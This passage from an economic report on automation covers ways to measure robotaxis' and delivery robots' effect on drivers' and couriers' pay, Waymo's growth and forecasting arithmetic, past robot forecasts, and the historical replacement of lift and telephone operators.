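Some Chinese cities have useful figures. Guangzhou's transport authority, for instance, has published average daily orders and takings per ride-hail car. If researchers also had the number of robotaxi trips, they could check whether takings fell fastest when robotaxi service expanded.

### Better ways to compare

Research on Uber's arrival provides a good model for such a study. Uber reached different US cities in different years, so *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared taxi drivers in cities that already had Uber with those in cities that didn't yet. After Uber arrived, taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to the other cities, but the number of taxi drivers did not fall. Robotaxis are now in 15 US metropolitan areas, with launches spread over several years, so researchers could use the same method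 for ride-hail drivers.

Researchers could also compare places within one city. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's service in Atlanta began with a zone of 65 square miles. If hourly earnings fell by 6 percent inside the zone and 2 percent outside it, the difference of 4 percentage points would exclude the effects of anything that affected the whole city, such as fuel prices or a poor tourist season.

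The weakness of this method is that drivers can cross the boundary. If drivers who lost trips downtown started working in the suburbs, they would take work from drivers already there. Earnings might then fall by 3 percent on both sides, and the comparison would show no effect. To detect the loss, researchers would need to compare earnings with those in a second city without robotaxis.

Gridwise could check how easily chance could produce the 2.76-point gap by taking many groups of five large cities without robotaxis and calculating each group's difference from the national figure. If gaps of nearly 3 points were common, the result for the robotaxi cities would be very weak evidence that robotaxis caused the gap.

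Uber passengers in Austin and Atlanta who request an ordinary ride may get a Waymo, depending partly on which car is nearby. Researchers could also compare passengers who made similar requests to see whether those who got a robotaxi later took more or fewer rides with human drivers. This would help show how many robotaxi rides are new business rather than replacements for rides with human drivers, but not how the remaining trips and pay are divided among drivers.

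These studies are needed because theory alone can't show whether workers have lost work or pay. Research described in UCLA Anderson Review suggests that adding robotaxis to a ride-hail fleet could harm or benefit drivers, depending on how the platform dispatches the robotaxis. Drivers can keep the busy areas if the app sends robotaxis to quiet ones, but they get only the remaining trips if robotaxis have first choice.

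### Couriers

Gridwise's robotaxi studies cover only drivers who carry passengers, so they can't show how couriers' earnings have changed where sidewalk robots operate. Any effect on couriers would be hard to detect at present, even in a good study.

Los Angeles, where Serve has 500 robots, is one of the most likely places to find an effect on couriers. At three to five deliveries each a day, the robots would make 1,500 to 2,500 deliveries daily if all of them were working. DoorDash handled 8.4 million orders a day in late 2025. If the Los Angeles metropolitan area, which has nearly 4 percent of the US population, accounted for even 3 percent of those, that would be about 250,000 orders a day, before counting Uber Eats or Grubhub. The robots would therefore make at most 1 percent of the area's deliveries. An effect of that size would be impossible to distinguish from the usual changes in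 fares, tips and the number of couriers.

Researchers should look for lost work or pay in a few neighbourhoods where delivery robots are concentrated, especially among short orders. They should compare couriers' pay per hour, counting waiting time as hours worked, instead of pay per order, because robots get the easy trips.

### Data that would settle the matter

Companies already have most of the necessary records but keep them private. California publishes the number of robotaxi rides, and Hubbard used that count to report Waymo's record month. New York publishes individual ride-hail trips with the driver's pay, so it could be a comparison city now. It would also be a good place to measure the effect if robotaxis were allowed to carry passengers there.

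The most convincing evidence of displacement would be a fall in drivers' work or pay that began when robotaxis arrived, was largest where robotaxis gave the most rides, and did not occur in similar cities without them.

| Data | Who has them | What they would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trips, waiting time, hours and pay of the same drivers, starting at least a year before robotaxis arrive | Uber, Lyft | Whether drivers lost work, or the sample changed |
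| Time and place of each pick-up | Uber, Lyft | Whether losses are larger inside robotaxi zones |
| Monthly sign-ups, departures and rejected applicants | Uber, Lyft | Whether the loss fell on people who left or never started |
| Robotaxi rides by neighbourhood and hour | Robotaxi companies, some regulators | Whether more robotaxi rides go with larger losses |
| Fares, fees and bonuses, with the dates of any rule changes | Uber, Lyft | How much of a pay change came from the platform |
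| Fuel, insurance and repair costs | Drivers | Whether take-home pay fell, and why |
| Courier and robot deliveries by distance and neighbourhood, with couriers' hours and pay | Delivery apps, robot companies | Whether robots take the quick orders and lower couriers' hourly pay |

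## Estimating how long replacement takes

The spread of robotaxis is well recorded and is the best available basis for estimating how long replacement takes, because no other service robot has gone from first tests to hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week. However, nobody has yet measured how much work robots have taken from drivers.

### Seventeen years of robotaxis

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009 and made the project a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

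| Stage | Date | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First tests on public roads, with a safety driver | 2009 | |
| First public-road ride with nobody at the wheel (Austin, with a blind passenger) | October 2015 | About 6 years |
| First paid driverless service open to the public (Phoenix) | October 2020 | 5 years |
| Paid driverless service in a second city (San Francisco) | August 2023 | 2 years 10 months |
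| 50,000 paid rides a week | May 2024 | 9 months |
| 100,000 | August 2024 | 3 months |
| 200,000 | February 2025 | 6 months |
| 400,000 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| 500,000 to 600,000 (estimate) | September 2026 | 7 months |

The project took eleven years to get from its first tests to a paid driverless service. The figure is 25 years if one counts from 1995, when a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals.

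Once paid rides begin, a more useful measure is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth:

**doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later figure ÷ earlier figure)**

Waymo's weekly rides doubled in three months, then in six, then in twelve. If they then grew from 400,000 to 600,000 in the seven months to September 2026, they were still doubling every 12 months (7 ÷ log₂ 1.5). If they reached only 500,000, the doubling time had lengthened to 22 months.

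Waymo's weekly rides grew almost linearly from May 2024 to February 2026, although people often call robotaxi growth exponential. Waymo added 50,000 weekly rides in the first three months, 100,000 in the next six and 200,000 in the next twelve. In each period, that is equivalent to adding 200,000 weekly rides a year.

The dates are approximate because companies like to announce round numbers, and Waymo may have passed 100,000 rides weeks before announcing it. If any announcement could be a month late, the three-month gap could be anywhere from two to four months, though the twelve-month gap would hardly change. Companies also have little reason to announce a bad month, but California's regulator publishes a total for every month. The September record that Hubbard reported was only about 8 percent above April's peak. At that pace, rides in the state would take nearly four years to double,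 although the pause in freeway rides probably slowed growth.

Waymo is opening in new cities much faster than before. It served five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It also opens to everyone sooner after admitting its first invited riders. This took three and a half years in Phoenix, where the first invited riders still had a safety driver, and ten months in San Francisco. In Dallas it took six months, during which nearly 150,000 people from the interest list rode in the cars (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

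Waymo can now bring its software to a new city quickly, but its total rides still grow by about the same number each year. This suggests that the number of cars, depots and customers now limits growth more than the software does, at least on city streets.

### From a growth rate to a date

Robotaxis would need to give between 6 and 8 million rides a week to do as much work as half the country's 204,200 taxi drivers, if each driver works full time and gives 60 to 80 rides a week. Waymo gives about 550,000 rides a week.

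Reaching that level would take 3.5 to 3.9 doublings. If rides double every 12 months, robotaxis reach it in 2030, and if they double every 22 months, in 2033. If rides keep growing by 200,000 a year, it takes another 28 to 38 years. The same ride data therefore support an estimate of four years or more than thirty, depending on whether one assumes exponential or linear growth. Rides from other companies would make all of these dates earlier.

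The size of Waymo's fleet at the end of 2027 should help show which curve is right. If rides per car stay at February's level, linear growth in rides implies just under 6,000 vehicles by then, and yearly doubling implies about 9,000. The fleet grew from 3,000 to 4,000 between February and October 2026, a doubling time of about 19 months. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would require the fleet to double every six months.

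### The other machines on the same stages

The other robots reached paid work much sooner after their first trials.

| Machine | First trials outside the lab | First paid work | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis (Waymo) | 2009 | 2020 | 500,000 to 600,000 rides a week |
| Sidewalk robots (Starship) | 2015 | 2018 | Nine million deliveries by October 2025, at two to three per robot per day |
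| Security robots (Knightscope) | About 2014 | 2015 | Roughly 50 to 180 robots, judging by revenue |
| Humanoids (Digit) | 2023 | 2024 | Nine customer sites, working in enclosures |

The time a machine takes to reach its first customer depends largely on how dangerous its mistakes are, and how fast it spreads afterwards depends on whether it saves customers money. Knightscope could sell an imperfect patrol robot almost at once because a robot's mistake in a car park seldom hurts anyone. It had paying clients five years before Waymo opened its driverless service, but more than ten years after getting its first clients, it still has very few robots at work.

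Humanoid robots only recently got their first paying customers, so their quick start is weak evidence that they will spread quickly. Epoch AI observed early in 2026 that the tasks robots were doing commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, were simpler ones that purpose-built systems already did well.

### What executives promised

From 2015 to 2019, executives made many dated promises about driverless cars.

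| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began removing safety monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
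| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless service at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production | About 4,000 vehicles of all kinds in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

All six promises were too early, which is not surprising, since the companies were competing for investors and engineers. Waymo's is the most instructive because the technology did arrive. The company overestimated how many cars it could put to use, and its current target for the end of 2027 is the same 20,000 cars it promised before.

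Companies developing humanoid robots now make similar promises. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Tesla has designed its Optimus production line to make a million robots a year, but this planned capacity doesn't show that there are buyers for that many.

Forecasts for household robots have been wrong for even longer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions and concluded that forecasters have always put general-purpose robots about a decade away. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst told *Time* magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020.

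### Rodney Brooks's scorecard, and forecasts that were too slow

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks made a long list of predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them publicly every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

Most of Brooks's dates take the form "no earlier than". For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach ten major US cities before 2025, and they reached ten in 2026. He also predicted that they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he already counts the 50-city prediction as correct, because he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year and could not see it reaching 50 in 2027. Waymo was in 14 by September,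 so his forecast was slightly low even over a few months, but 50 before 2028 still looks out of reach.

A prediction that something will happen no earlier than a given date is wrong only if it happens sooner. Brooks expects a robot that can help elderly people out of bed, wash them and help them use the toilet no earlier than 2028, so he will be right whether it arrives in 2028 or 2060. His record is good evidence against the executives' dates, but a care aide can't use it to estimate when the robot will arrive.

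One of Brooks's dates does look too late. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo's passengers can already choose almost any address in its service areas. Brooks leaves the prediction open because Waymo relies on remote staff, and on gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers leave open. He is right that this is less than companies promised in 2018, but taxi drivers still lose fares to the service.

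Brooks also expects the hands of working robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Nobody will be able to score this prediction without a list of tasks to test. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge of humanoids.

Other sceptics have been more clearly wrong. *The New Division of Labor*, by the economists Levy and Murnane (2004), used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to automate. Google's cars were driving in city traffic by 2010. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) presented the sceptics as vindicated because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order covered only Cruise's cars, and four months after the article, Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week.

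Optimists tend to treat a demonstration as a product and forget how long it takes to build and sell that product in large numbers. Pessimists tend to assume that no new methods or companies will appear. Levy and Murnane had good reason to doubt that anyone could write down the rules for a left turn, but engineers later trained software on examples instead. Both sides also use terms such as "self-driving" and "at scale" so loosely that they can argue afterwards about whether a forecast came true. A forecast is much easier to check if it gives a place, a number and a date, such as 9,000 driverless cars in the United States by December 2027.

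### Fifty years of robots learning physical work

In Anthropic's study of robots, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found that pay and employment fell more in exposed jobs than in others over the past 50 years. This is consistent with robots displacing workers, but the exposed jobs also faced competition from imports, weaker unions and machinery other than robots. Taxi driving, for example, is near the top of today's exposure ranking, but there were no paid driverless taxis for the public until 2020, so any earlier decline in drivers' pay had other causes.

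For timing, the study's estimate of how fast robots have learned is more useful. Each year, they have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work that they previously couldn't do. They can now do 74 percent, which leaves 26 percent, and that remainder shrinks by a fiftieth each year:

**share robots can do after n years = 100 − 26 × 0.98ⁿ**

The share is about 79 percent after ten years, 83 percent after 20, and 88 percent after 40. Reading the 2 percent as two percentage points a year would wrongly give 94 percent after ten years.

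As a rough check, running the formula backwards implies that robots could do about 29 percent of physical work 50 years ago, when few workplaces had one. That seems high, but the 74 percent includes work that robots can do only in places designed around them, which factories could already provide in the 1970s.

Robots' progress from orderly settings to unpredictable ones may matter more for service workers than the rise from 74 to 79 percent, even though that progress doesn't increase the total.

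### Whether the past rate is still a good guide

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks models that control robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months it rose about nine times as fast, to 43 percent. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then also began to improve quickly.

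General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Researchers used to argue that such models were too slow and too poor at reasoning about space and physical cause and effect to fully control a robot. Isola (2026) thinks, in *Robot-Use Agents*, that these limitations are starting to disappear. If so, robots will benefit from the enormous sums companies spend on language models for other purposes, which was not true for most of the past 50 years.

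Playground's headline figure makes the change look larger than it is. Its index rose more than ninefold in three months, but the index measures the odds that the leading model beats π0, an early robot model from Physical Intelligence. Those odds rose from about 11:1 to 104:1, which means the leading model's win rate rose from 92 to 99 percent of comparisons.

It may also be reasonable to keep the old rate, because three months is a short period and the past 50 years already include leaps such as the rapid improvement of computer vision in the 2010s. Playground itself finds that robots are still slow, that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and that the best systems cost the most. It projects that, if the recent pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. An employer pays about that much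 for half an hour of a janitor's work, so the robot would save money only on tasks that take a person longer.

Robots' abilities will probably improve faster than the 2 percent rate over the next ten years. If robots learned five times as fast, they could do 91 percent of physical work by 2036 instead of 79 percent. But robots currently cost too much to use for nearly all the work they can do, and Anthropic's 40-year projection for cost doesn't depend on the 2 percent rate. Better AI will speed up replacement mainly if it makes robots faster and reduces the supervision they need.

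### Lift operators and telephone operators

Two older service jobs show how long a job can survive after somebody has built a machine that does the work.

Lifts that passengers could work themselves were on sale by about 1900, mostly for houses and small blocks of flats. In a busy office tower, an operator still had to stop level with the floor, work the doors and decide when to leave. Engineers automated these tasks gradually. In 1945, a strike by lift operators and other building workers in New York kept many people from reaching their offices, which gave owners more reason to change. In 1950, the manufacturer Otis installed a group of operatorless lifts in a Dallas office building. Passengers had to get used to riding without an operator, and owners mostly waited until their old lifts needed modernising. Most operators had gone by the 1970s.

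So it took about 50 years to automate the whole job and another 20 or so to replace most of the workers. Automation rarely eliminates an occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) traced the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation.

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, didn't start replacing its operators until 1919. It converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

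Because AT&T converted cities to automatic exchanges in different years, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare young women's jobs before and after the change with those in cities that still had manual exchanges. It studied mainly smaller cities, where the whole telephone service often changed over in one night. AT&T mostly hired young, white, American-born women as operators, and the number of them in that job fell by 50 to 80 percent after the change.

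Young women who entered the job market after a city converted were no less likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew. But Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's records from one census to the next and found that existing operators in converted cities were more likely than those elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

Replacing telephone operators took 86 years nationally, but an operator could lose her job overnight when her city's exchange was automated. A slow national average therefore does little to protect workers whose employer or city automates early. Ride-hail drivers are unlikely to lose their jobs that suddenly, because robotaxis enter a city a few hundred at a time. Guards and hotel workers are more exposed to sudden job loss, as the operators were, because one company can decide to automate a whole site.

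### Which delays can shrink

AI is already shortening the time it takes to program a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model could not connect to a robot dog without human help, but a newer model that Ilie and colleagues tested in 2026 needed only minutes. Production can also speed up a great deal, since a manufacturer with enough orders can build a large factory within a few years.

Permit approvals show no such trend. California took much longer to approve Waymo's latest expansion than either of the two before it. Better software may strengthen a company's application, but officials still have to read it and hear objections, and one serious accident can delay approval.

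Replacing equipment may take as long as it did for lifts. A restaurant that refitted its kitchen last year won't do it again soon to make room for a frying robot. If general-purpose robots work, they could avoid some of the delay that purpose-built machines face, because they are meant to operate in existing kitchens with existing tools.

How quickly customers will accept automation is harder to predict. Passengers took decades to trust lifts without operators, but many Waymo customers soon paid extra for a car without a driver. People may be slower to accept a machine that helps an elderly parent out of bed.

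These delays add up. Suppose a robot can clean hotel rooms well and cheaply. If factories need two years to produce it in large numbers, hotel chains test it for a year, and a tenth of hotels then adopt it each year, half of all hotels will have it after eight years. If AI halves the first two delays, the total falls only to six and a half years, because it still takes five years for half of hotels to adopt the robot.
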